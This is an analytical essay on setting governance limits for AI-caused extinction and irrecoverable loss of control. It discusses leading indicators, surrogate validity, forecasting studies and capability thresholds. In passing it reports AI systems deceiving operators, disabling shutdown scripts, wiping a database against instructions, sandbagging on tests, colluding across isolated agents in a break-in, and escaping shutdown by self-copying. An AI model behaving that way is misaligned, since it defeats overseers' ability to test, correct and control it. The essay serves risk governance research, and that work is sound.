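# Leading Indicators for Extinction and Irrecoverable Loss of Control in a Governance Objective

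## An objective that puts survival and human control first, and the data it lacks

A governance objective is the quantity that a government, a regulator or an AI planner tries to maximise, together with the limits it must respect. The quantity is usually a measure of human welfare, such as health, income or life satisfaction. The limits rule out certain options, however much welfare they are expected to produce.

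Advanced AI has drawn particular attention to two limits on policy. A policy should not cause human extinction, and it should not leave people permanently unable to steer their own future. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to study how people might lose control of AI systems. They name three existential threats that could follow: human extinction, lasting disempowerment, and a collapse of civilisation too deep to recover from. The two limits cover all three, because an irrecoverable collapse would also leave people unable to steer their future. The objective therefore has to rule out extinction and irrecoverable loss of control before it counts welfare.

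Extinction and irrecoverable loss of control are hard to set limits on because nobody can observe either one in time to act. A government can cap a pollutant because it can measure the pollutant, and if the cap is too high, hospital data will show the harm. For extinction or loss of control, that data would have to be replaced by a leading indicator, a quantity that changes early enough before the outcome for someone to act on it.

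### The objective in symbols

Let π stand for a policy. It could be a set of laws, a company's release plan or a sequence of actions by an AI system. Let W(π) be the welfare that people can expect under it. The objective is then:

choose π to maximise W(π)

subject to P(extinction | π) ≤ a and P(irrecoverable loss of control | π) ≤ b

The numbers a and b are fixed upper limits on the two probabilities. Each limit needs a stated time period, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 1% over a century.

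"Safety first" could mean this rule or a couple of others, and they give different answers. For example, policy A carries a yearly risk of 50 in a million and yields 100 units of welfare, policy B carries 90 in a million and yields 150, and policy C carries 200 in a million and yields 400.

**Strict ordering** ranks options from lowest to highest risk and uses welfare only to break ties. It selects A, and would still select A if B's risk were 51 in a million and its welfare a thousand times higher. Exact ties between probabilities are very rare, so welfare almost never affects the decision.

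**A ceiling** of 100 in a million picks B. It excludes C, then compares A and B on welfare alone, treating risks of 50 and 90 in a million as equal. If every available policy exceeds the ceiling, the rule selects nothing, so it needs a fallback such as "take the lowest risk until something fits". A ceiling of exactly zero would always exclude every policy.

**A risk penalty** subtracts from welfare in proportion to risk. With a penalty of one unit per one-in-a-million of risk, A scores 50, B scores 60 and C scores 200, so C ranks first. Under this rule, enough welfare can outweigh any amount of risk.

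Strict ordering and the ceiling are both lexical constraints, meaning that a policy's welfare counts only if the policy meets the requirement, and no welfare gain can make up for breaking it. The third form, which weighs risk against welfare, is not a lexical constraint because a large enough welfare gain can justify more risk. The three forms also create different incentives for the decision-maker. The ceiling suits anyone who wants a firm constraint but still wants welfare to decide among the policies that meet it.

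### What counts as losing control

Extinction means that no human beings remain alive. Loss of control is much harder to define, and existing definitions describe different events.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes. This definition depends on what one operator can do. If a company cannot recall a runaway agent but its cloud provider can switch the agent off the next morning, the operator has lost control even though humanity has not. The definition is therefore too broad for a constraint that overrides all welfare.

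Official definitions disagree about the bar as well. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a multi-country expert assessment, requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, test the two wordings on a real case in which a coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the EU wording covers it. The other plainly does not. (They doubt that the EU drafters meant to go so far, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant impact on the European market.)

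They propose grading events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. An event that scores low on both, like the wiped database, is a "Deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it at a cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe, and society can never recover from it.

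Plotting scenarios by severity and persistence is a good idea, but the measurement behind the two axes is weak. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. They classed eight of these as Bounded and four as Strict, and all four Strict scenarios were human extinction. Because the cost of persistence was difficult to estimate, they used the same dollar figure for both axes, as they acknowledge, so every scenario gets the same score for persistence as for severity. The graph therefore cannot show a permanent loss that does little economic damage, or a very damaging one that people could reverse within a year. They also leave gradual human disempowerment out of scope. Disempowerment that left everyone alive and well fed but unable to change anything important would do little economic damage, and might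 even show up as growth. An objective needs a second constraint, in addition to the one on extinction, to cover this case.

To cover it, the definition has to start from what people lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, because the sun will rise anyway. On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. Control also comes in degrees and depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level, so a department can lose control of its budget while the company keeps control of the department.

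This definition alone is far too broad for a hard constraint. Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in their sense for a long time, and that AI well below superintelligence can add to the loss, so any limit on it would already be exceeded. The word "irrecoverable" narrows the definition to an existential outcome, and their idea of levels helps define that word. People can recover from a loss at one level as long as somebody at a higher level can notice it, decide to reverse it and carry out the decision. The loss becomes irrecoverable when everyone has lost those means of repair too, with no realistic prospect of rebuilding them.

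Whether people can recover from a harm is a stricter test than whether the harm persists. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, but they don't address whether the damage already done can be repaired, and recoverability depends on that. In one of their Bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, so people interrupt the harm by taking the machines offline. Recovery is slow and the year is terrible, but people are in charge at the end of it.

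The definition does not depend on how quickly control is lost. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss, where an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and they note that a sudden takeover or years of accumulation could lead to the same outcome. Slow loss complicates measurement. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be difficult to say when control was lost, so even complete records might not establish a date.

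### Why the record is empty

Estimating a probability from data normally takes some cases where the event happened and some where it did not, but neither extinction nor irrecoverable loss of control has happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist, although the same report lists many documented cases of behavior such as AI systems deceiving operators and disabling shutdown scripts. These findings are consistent because the documented behaviors are only possible steps toward loss of control, and nobody has data on how often such steps lead to it.

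Governments also can't run repeated trials like those in medicine, where a researcher can give a drug to half the patients. There is only one planet on which to test whether a licensing law lowers the risk of extinction, and the AI systems will have changed by the end of the test.

The third gap is the worst. Forecasters ordinarily improve by comparing their predictions with what happens. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 50 will look right every year until extinction happens, and then nobody will be left to learn from the error. After an irrecoverable loss of control, people could still see the mistake, but by definition they could not reverse the loss. All the usable feedback therefore comes from years in which neither happened, and it always makes the forecaster look right.

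### What a clean record is worth

Years in which nothing happened do carry some information, and it is possible to say exactly how much. Suppose the yearly probability of the outcome is p, the same every year, with each year independent of the others. The chance of n event-free years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For 80 years, roughly the span since the first nuclear weapons:

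(1 − p)^80 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037

Eighty clean years therefore bound the yearly risk at about 3.7%. Other records work out as follows.

| Event-free years | Highest yearly risk compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Eighty years of survival cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a yearly extinction risk of 3.7%, which would give about a 98% chance of extinction within a century. Supporting a yearly ceiling of 1 in 10,000 from the record alone would take about 30,000 event-free years, several times longer than writing has existed.

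The first row applies to AI agents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues date the shift from text generators to autonomous agents to the last five years, and five years without an event give an upper bound of 45% on the risk, which is too high to be useful.

Somebody with a firm prior belief that the risk is tiny can report a much lower number than 3.7%, but that number will have come from the prior. A policy exactly at a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year would produce 80 clean years with a probability of 99.2%, and a policy with ten times that risk would do so with a probability of 92.3%. Seeing the clean record shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.07, so it barely helps distinguish a policy that obeys the constraint from one that exceeds it tenfold.

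Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes constant risk. If the danger grows with AI capability, the decades before capable systems existed provide very little evidence about the risk once they exist.

### The anthropic shadow

Some authors think even this overstates what we can learn from survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that observed frequencies systematically underestimate the rate of catastrophes that destroy their observers, because survivors always find a record without one. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have survived to see.

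Suppose 100 worlds each face a disaster that has a 50% chance of striking and, when it strikes, a 90% chance of killing everyone. On average, 50 worlds escape the disaster and five live through it. Of the 55 worlds with survivors, only five, or 9%, have the disaster in their past, although its true chance was 50%. If the disaster always kills everyone, no surviving world has one in its past, whatever the true chance. In that extreme case, Ćirković and colleagues conclude, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

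Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, made a similar point about cosmic disasters. They argued that if intelligent observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out with 99% confidence that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years. They instead based their bound on when habitable planets formed, which is evidence from outside the survivors' own history. No comparable outside sample exists for advanced AI.

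Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this worry is a mistake. He grants that past frequencies run below the true rate among worlds that survive. But he argues that survival is itself evidence for a low rate, and that the two effects cancel.

In his model, a supervolcanic eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. The probability that n generations see k eruptions and survive them all is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k. Q^k doesn't depend on P, so it cancels when comparing values of P. The remaining factors are the formula for k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P, and no one thinks coin tosses need an anthropic correction. When k is zero, the formula becomes (1 − P)^n, the expression used for the table above.

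The opposing intuition comes from an analogy with fishing, in which someone whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only big ones. Thomas replies that it depends on how she got the net. If she knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. The disagreement is over whether people may likewise treat their existence this late in history as something they have learned, or have to take it for granted before they look at the record. Thomas imagines a Martian who faces no such danger and studies the Earth's geology from a distance. She would reason like the coin-tosser. It would be strange if an Earthling with the same rock samples had to reach a different answer, and Thomas's argument seems stronger.

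80 years are too few to support a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, whoever is right. They support a bound of 3.7% if Thomas is right, and a weaker bound, or perhaps none, if Ćirković and colleagues are. The dispute mainly concerns extinction, since people could survive a loss of control and record it.

### From probabilities to indicators

A planner who cannot estimate the two probabilities cannot check whether a policy obeys them. The usual way out is to swap them for things that people can measure:

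choose π to maximise W(π)

subject to I_k(π) ≤ t_k for every indicator k

Each I_k is an indicator and each t_k is its limit. The indicators might include an AI system's score on a test of dangerous abilities, the share of important AI decisions that no working check covers, the share of computing power held by a few actors, and the yearly number of serious incidents. When higher values of an indicator are safer, the constraint uses the shortfall.

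Intelligence agencies did something similar in the Cold War. They could not compute the probability of an attack, so they listed what an enemy would do beforehand, such as massing equipment, and watched for it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt this method to AI. Their indicators are behaviours to watch for, and their "indications" are documented cases of those behaviours. Their warning levels run from 0, where nothing has been observed, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. An analyst can apply the scale because it does not include a probability of catastrophe.

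The second problem protects people only if every policy that keeps the indicators under their limits also keeps the two probabilities under a and b. There is no data on the outcomes to test this condition.

It is also a claim about policies that an optimiser has picked for scoring well. An optimiser is any person, institution or AI system that searches among options for the one with the best score, such as a government, a regulator, a company deciding what to release under the regulator's rules, or an AI planner choosing its next action. The formula is the same for all of them, but their options differ. A regulator may be able to redefine I_k, and a company often produces the figures that go into it. An AI planner may be the system that I_k measures.

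## When an indicator can stand in for an outcome nobody can observe

Medical researchers often use indicators in place of outcomes. Finding out whether a heart drug prevents deaths can take years and thousands of patients, so they often judge the drug by something that responds sooner, such as blood pressure. They have worked out what must be true for this substitution to be safe, and in one well-known case it was not safe.

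Their work distinguishes correlates, leading indicators and surrogates. A correlate is a quantity that tends to be higher, or lower, when the outcome is more likely. A leading indicator is a correlate that gives early warning. A surrogate is used in place of the outcome to judge an action, so the action's effect on the surrogate has to reveal its effect on the outcome. A leading indicator is enough for monitoring danger, but a limit such as I_k(π) ≤ t_k needs a surrogate because planners will choose policies for their effect on the indicator.

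### The heart-rhythm trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well, and doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives.

The investigators first tried the drugs on every patient and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug that had worked for them or to a placebo, so everyone in the drug group was taking a drug known to improve their indicator. The investigators stopped both drugs in 1989, when it became clear that more patients were dying on them than on placebo. In the full results, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared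 with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Extra beats were a good leading indicator of death but a poor surrogate for it. The usual explanation is that they were a sign of heart damage, and that the drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage and also caused lethal rhythms in some patients. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves an indicator, and a better indicator goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. In CAST, the drugs did harm in a way that didn't depend on their effect on extra beats. The paradox can also arise when a treatment improves the indicator on average, if it does so in many people who were never in danger and worsens the indicator in the few who were.

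An AI equivalent would be a training method that stopped a system from deceiving its testers but made it more likely to deceive everyone else.

### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice published the standard criterion for a surrogate in 1989. With a policy π in place of a drug and an indicator I in place of the heartbeats, its central condition is:

P(outcome | I, π) = P(outcome | I)

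Once we know an indicator's value, knowing which policy produced it should not improve our prediction of the outcome. The indicator in CAST, the number of extra heartbeats, fails this test badly. If two patients have equally few extra beats and one of them is taking flecainide, that patient is at higher risk of dying.

A surrogate that met the criterion would solve the problem described in the previous section. A policy's total risk is the average of the risks at each indicator value it might produce. Suppose the criterion holds for every policy, and the risk of extinction is at most *a* at every indicator value up to *t*. Then any policy that keeps the indicator at or below *t* has a risk of extinction of at most *a*.

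Requiring an indicator to work for every policy is demanding. Prentice was comparing a few treatments in a trial, whereas a planner can search for policies that nobody has tried. An indicator that works for ten familiar policies might fail for an eleventh, and an optimiser is more likely to find the eleventh if it scores well on welfare.

Testing the criterion also takes data on the outcome. The CAST investigators learned that the extra beats were misleading by counting how many of the 89 patients who died were in each group. Without that count, they would have had no reason to doubt a drug that cut extra beats by 80%. Every proposed indicator of extinction lacks such outcome data. Another way to validate surrogates is to compare many trials and see whether larger effects on the indicator go with larger effects on the outcome, but this needs even more outcome data.

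When there is no data on the outcome itself, people who want to use an indicator can argue that it tracks a necessary step toward that outcome, check it against smaller harms, or ask forecasters what they would conclude from it.

### Arguing from a necessary step

If an outcome cannot happen without a certain step, it cannot be more probable than the step:

P(outcome | π) ≤ P(step | π)

The best substitute is an indicator of something the catastrophe can't happen without, because it needs no record of past catastrophes and holds however hard an optimiser searches. For example, an AI system needs access to outside computers to escape shutdown by running copies of itself on them. A policy that keeps the yearly chance of such access below 1 in 10,000 therefore keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe by that route below 1 in 10,000 too.

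An upper bound on the probability that an escaped copy leads to the outcome doesn't cover other routes. The disruption Chin and colleagues describe and the passive loss Barrett and colleagues describe don't require an escaped copy. Bounding the probability of the whole outcome means listing every route, finding a necessary step in each, and adding up the probabilities of those steps. The total is invalid if the list misses even one route.

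Choosing a very general step avoids this problem but makes the bound too loose to be useful. Almost any route by which AI could cause extinction arguably requires very capable AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups with opposite views of the danger how likely AI was to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median answers were 90% and 88%. The resulting bound on the risk of extinction is about 90%, and a limit strict enough to lower it would amount to a ban on advanced AI.

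The inequality applies to whether an AI system can obtain outside computers, but a regulator sees whether it did so in a test. If the test misses the ability, the regulator's bound applies to the test result rather than to the ability.

### Checking against smaller harms

AI systems already cause harms that people survive and record, such as financial losses and service failures. A regulator could use these records to test surrogacy by checking whether an indicator rose before the harms and whether policies that lowered the indicator also reduced the harms. The test could also cover accident precursors, which are events that stopped partway to a disaster.

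It tests the wrong outcome, though, and the result carries over only if small and large harms have the same causes. In CAST, for example, the investigators tracked extra heartbeats, a mild version of the rhythm disturbances they feared. The drugs reduced the extra beats but increased the severe disturbances that caused most of the deaths in the trial.

With AI, there are two further reasons to expect that patterns in small harms won't extend to large ones. First, people fix the cause of a small harm and carry on, so data on small harms come entirely from cases where correction still worked. Second, the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at avoiding warning events, according to an argument Will Aldred noted in a comment on a Forecasting Research Institute study. If so, an indicator that worked well on systems that are bad at avoiding such events could fail on the most dangerous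 ones.

### Asking forecasters

The third substitute is to ask people how much an event would change their estimate of the risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate short-term predictions, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events before then that would change it substantially. The study counted a fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction.

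The research team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated all 75, spending about a minute on each. They later spent roughly 20 minutes per question on a smaller set, which included 13 of the 75 and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For each event c, a forecaster gave the probability of c, the probability of extinction (U), and the probability of U if c happened.

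McCaslin and colleagues used these to compute the event's value of information, which measures how far the forecaster expects to move on learning whether c happened. If p is the original probability of extinction and q the revised one, the size of the move is:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information averages the two possible moves, weighted by how likely each is:

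P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

A forecaster who is already nearly certain can't expect to change their forecast much, so McCaslin and colleagues divided the result by its maximum, the value of learning with certainty whether extinction will happen. The percentage is the expected share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the event would remove.

A rare event can score highly if the forecaster would react to it strongly enough. For example, one forecaster gave a 0.5% probability to an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" by 2030, in which AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their money, voting, free movement, the internet, housing or work. If it happened, this forecaster would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. If it didn't, the probability of extinction would have to fall to about 0.05%. The two weighted moves are 0.00183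 and 0.00015, which add up to 0.00198. The maximum for someone starting at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the event scores 25%.

The table gives the averages for some of the questions. The risk multiplier is the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by the original probability.

| Event | Superforecasters: share of maximum | Superforecasters: risk multiplier | Experts: share of maximum | Experts: risk multiplier |
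|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and experts judge the response ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | 23.2 | not asked | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 3.55% | 13.4 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 0.8 |
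| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human aims, by 2070 | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |
| Best platform question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, by mid-2027 | 0.28% | not given | not asked | not asked |

The interviews produced better questions than the platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions, and those resolving by 2030 were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The comparison is a little unfair, because the platform questions were popular ones not written to be informative about extinction.

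But even the best question would remove only 6.34% of the average superforecaster's uncertainty. That question is also about an event that kills a million people, which would be very late for a leading indicator.

The ranking is also fragile. Only seven people rated the top question, and its score depends largely on one strong opinion. The runner-up's score depends largely on the forecaster in the worked example. Without that person's 25%, the other seven average about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The experts' scores come from even fewer people, four to six per question.

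The ratings weren't stable over time either. Seven of the superforecasters answered another survey in 2024, and their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% for the whole group in July 2023. Two people accounted for most of the rise, one of whom moved from 1% to 4.2%.

A bigger sample would help with all of this, but not with the main weakness. Value of information measures how much people expect an event to change their minds, and they could be wrong about what the event means. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of two years or less, and that little is known about how accurate conditional forecasts are. Their own forecasters often first gave answers that broke the rules of probability.

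Most of the short-term questions resolve in 2030, so their results are not available as of late 2026. Once they resolve, researchers can score the forecasters on whether the events happened. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest asking the same people whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. Neither check can show whether an event made extinction 13 times as likely.

### Two groups on opposite sides of the ceiling

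In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week companion study with people who disagreed about AI. The participants were 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They worked together to identify events by 2030 that would change their views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

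The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason.

This disagreement makes a governance objective with a ceiling unworkable. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the concerned group's 20% is a yearly risk of about 29 in 10,000, and the skeptics' 0.12% is about 0.16 in 10,000. If the ceiling were 1 in 10,000 per year, the concerned group would conclude that the world is far over it, and the skeptics that it is well under it.

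Near-term indicators would not resolve the disagreement between the two groups. The question expected to narrow it most was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would on average shrink the gap between the risk estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Some popular indicators would narrow it less. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from a US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed, or from US economic growth averaging 4% a year.

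Neither study covers the second limit in the objective, irrecoverable loss of control. McCaslin and colleagues asked only about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues added a collapse of population or output lasting a million years, which leaves out lasting disempowerment. They also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. That question comes closer to loss of control, but nobody connected it to indicators.

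### Signals and causes

A conditional forecast can describe either what an event would cause, with everything else held fixed, or what the event would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants had the second meaning in mind. They give the example of new AI regulations, which might lower the risk. But if the regulations passed because AI had become alarming, a sensible forecaster who heard the news might raise their estimate of the risk.

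This matters for a constraint because forecasts of the second kind can identify a leading indicator but not a surrogate. They don't show what happens when someone changes the indicator on purpose. A planner who read them as causal claims might block the regulations to keep the estimated risk down. Doctors made a similar mistake with the extra heartbeats, which were a real sign of who was in danger.

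It can be unclear whether a warning event should raise or lower an estimate of risk. In the conditional-trees study, administrative disempowerment raised the experts' estimates by a factor of 1.9 on average, which would take their average from 17% to about 32%. Aldred accepted that such an event would suggest AI was more dangerous, but thought it might also shock governments and companies into action, so the overall effect could be in either direction.

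The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the event had lowered estimates in the companion study, where it consisted of two separate disasters in which AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people. In the version that participants considered for about an hour, the concerned group's median estimate was 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. The institute suggested that experts might expect a weaker response to disempowerment than to deaths, and cautioned that very few people had answered.

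The companion study's results conflicted, however. Participants also spent about ten minutes making quick forecasts about an escalating series of disasters, and the concerned group's median was 37% if the series happened and 23% if it didn't. The skeptics' estimates rose in both versions. These results are not good grounds for concluding that warning events raise or lower the risk, so a regulator can't use them to determine whether limiting the number of such events would protect people or deprive them of warning.

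### What one reading is worth

Even a good indicator moves the estimate less than people might expect. Suppose a regulator puts the probability of an existential outcome at 5%. An indicator appears in 60% of the worlds heading for that outcome and 20% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the indicator appears, the calculation is:

prior odds = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

new odds = 0.053 × 3 ≈ 0.158

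new probability = 0.158 / 1.158 ≈ 14%

If it doesn't appear, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, and the probability falls to about 2.6%.

The ratio of 3 is hard to establish. It should come from counting how often the indicator preceded the outcome, but there are no cases to count. Forecasters' opinions vary far too much to replace that count. The superforecaster who went from 0.1% to 10% on administrative disempowerment was using a likelihood ratio of about 111. Three of the other superforecasters wouldn't have changed their estimates at all, which is a ratio of 1, and another would have lowered theirs. Starting from a probability of 5%, a ratio of 111 raises it to 85%, while a ratio of 1 leaves it at 5%.

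The ratio can also change once regulators use the indicator as a limit. If companies learn to prevent the indicator from appearing without changing the underlying danger, it will be absent whether or not disaster is coming, so its absence is not evidence of safety and the risk is still 5%. A regulator using the old ratio would report a risk of 2.6% and might allow something riskier as a result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measures once people use it as a target or limit.

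### Five tests for a candidate

No candidate can pass Prentice's test for extinction, but it is possible to rule out the ones with obvious faults.

1. Necessity: at least one serious route to the outcome has to pass through whatever the indicator measures. Whoever proposes the indicator should name the routes it leaves out.
2. Lead time: the indicator has to change early enough for people to notice, decide and act. A million deaths might leave too little time.
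3. Measurability: different people using the same evidence should get about the same value, without relying on the word of the company or AI system under the limit.
4. A clear direction: people who disagree about the size of the risk should still agree on whether a higher value is worse. The pathogen question in the conditional-trees study fails, since the superforecasters' average multiplier was 1.9 and the experts' was 0.8.
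5. Stability when acted on: lowering the indicator should lower the risk by whatever means people lower it, including the cheapest.

The last test separates a surrogate from a leading indicator, and attractive candidates easily fail it. Both groups of forecasters rated the question about developers disabling a power-seeking AI system as fairly informative. A limit on the number of such shutdowns would be perverse, because a company could keep it at zero by leaving the systems running. In the companion study, the most informative short-term question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would come to see a much higher risk by 2030. Their estimates may well be worth watching, but a planner required to keep those estimates below a limit could comply by persuading the superforecasters that the risk was low.

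## Capability thresholds

AI companies rely heavily on tests of what their models can do. They set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which they will add safeguards or stop, and test new models against it. Testing capabilities is attractive because a model that cannot do something dangerous is safe whatever its aims, and aims are much harder to test.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, call this an inability argument. Applied to loss of control, it runs:

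1. An AI system cannot take control from people unless it has certain abilities.
2. If a system had those abilities, tests would reveal them.
3. Tests of this system have not revealed them.
4. Therefore this system cannot take control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first is an example of arguing from a necessary step.

### One model or many

The first premise is hard to deny if "system" includes everything an AI model can draw on, such as its tools, its copies, other models and the people who help it. But a company that tests one model at a time can miss what several models could do together.

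Repetition is sometimes enough for a model to succeed at a task it usually fails. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a well-defended network on each attempt. If attempts are independent, a tester who gives it ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing ten failures (0.99^10), but someone who runs 500 copies has a 99% chance that at least one gets in (1 − 0.99^500). Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance of a break-in would be lower than 99%, but testing one copy is still weak evidence about what 500 could do.

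Copies can also share what they learn. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 agents took part and exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the agents did not run on Astra, the model that later became OpenAI's first to reach its highest cybersecurity threshold. A rule that took effect only at that threshold would therefore not have stopped them.

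Passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, does not require AI systems to have any special ability. A company could hand its budgets and security to mediocre systems because they are cheap, and find years later that nobody on the staff can take the work back. The first premise covers only AI systems seizing control, so it does not rule out people giving up control in this way.

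### Abilities that tests miss

A negative test is only as good as the test's ability to detect what it is looking for. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test catches the ability 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the probability becomes:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the test catches the ability only half the time, the probability is 11%. To get it below 1 in 10,000 from the test alone, the regulator would need a detection rate of about 99.96%. Nobody can establish that rate for an ability that no model has yet shown, because there are no positive cases to try the test on.

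Tests can miss a model's abilities partly because developers learn how to use a model after they have built it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the example of GPT-4, which could already reason productively in steps before OpenAI trained models specifically to draw this ability out. That later training led to modern reasoning models. A test of GPT-4 at its release would have understated what developers could get from a model like it.

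Better prompts and tools can make a model more capable without any retraining. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) therefore recommends that testers try as hard as an attacker would to bring out the model's capabilities, use extra computing time, and repeat the tests during training and after release. Even thorough testers may miss capabilities if the model deliberately underperforms.

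Capability thresholds can also fail because nobody has thought of the right test. Pachocki expects OpenAI's next models to have new abilities but does not know what they will be. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he admitted the company may not be testing for them.

Progress between tests can also be very fast. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If the threshold had been 60%, scores would have gone from far below it to well above it in three months. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might reach the "High" level. This is the right default for a lexical constraint because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a model is below the threshold.

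### Compute, capability and risk

A regulator can set a threshold on a model's capability, on compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), or on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three.

**Compute thresholds** are the easiest to apply because a developer knows how much compute a model will use before training starts. But compute is a very rough guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and model designs can raise capability without more compute. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. Three years after a law sets a limit of 10^25 operations, a model just under the limit will match one that would have needed 8 × 10^25 when the law passed. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first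 filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the danger and are recommended as the main trigger for safeguards. The danger also depends on other factors, including who can use the model and how well society can defend itself.

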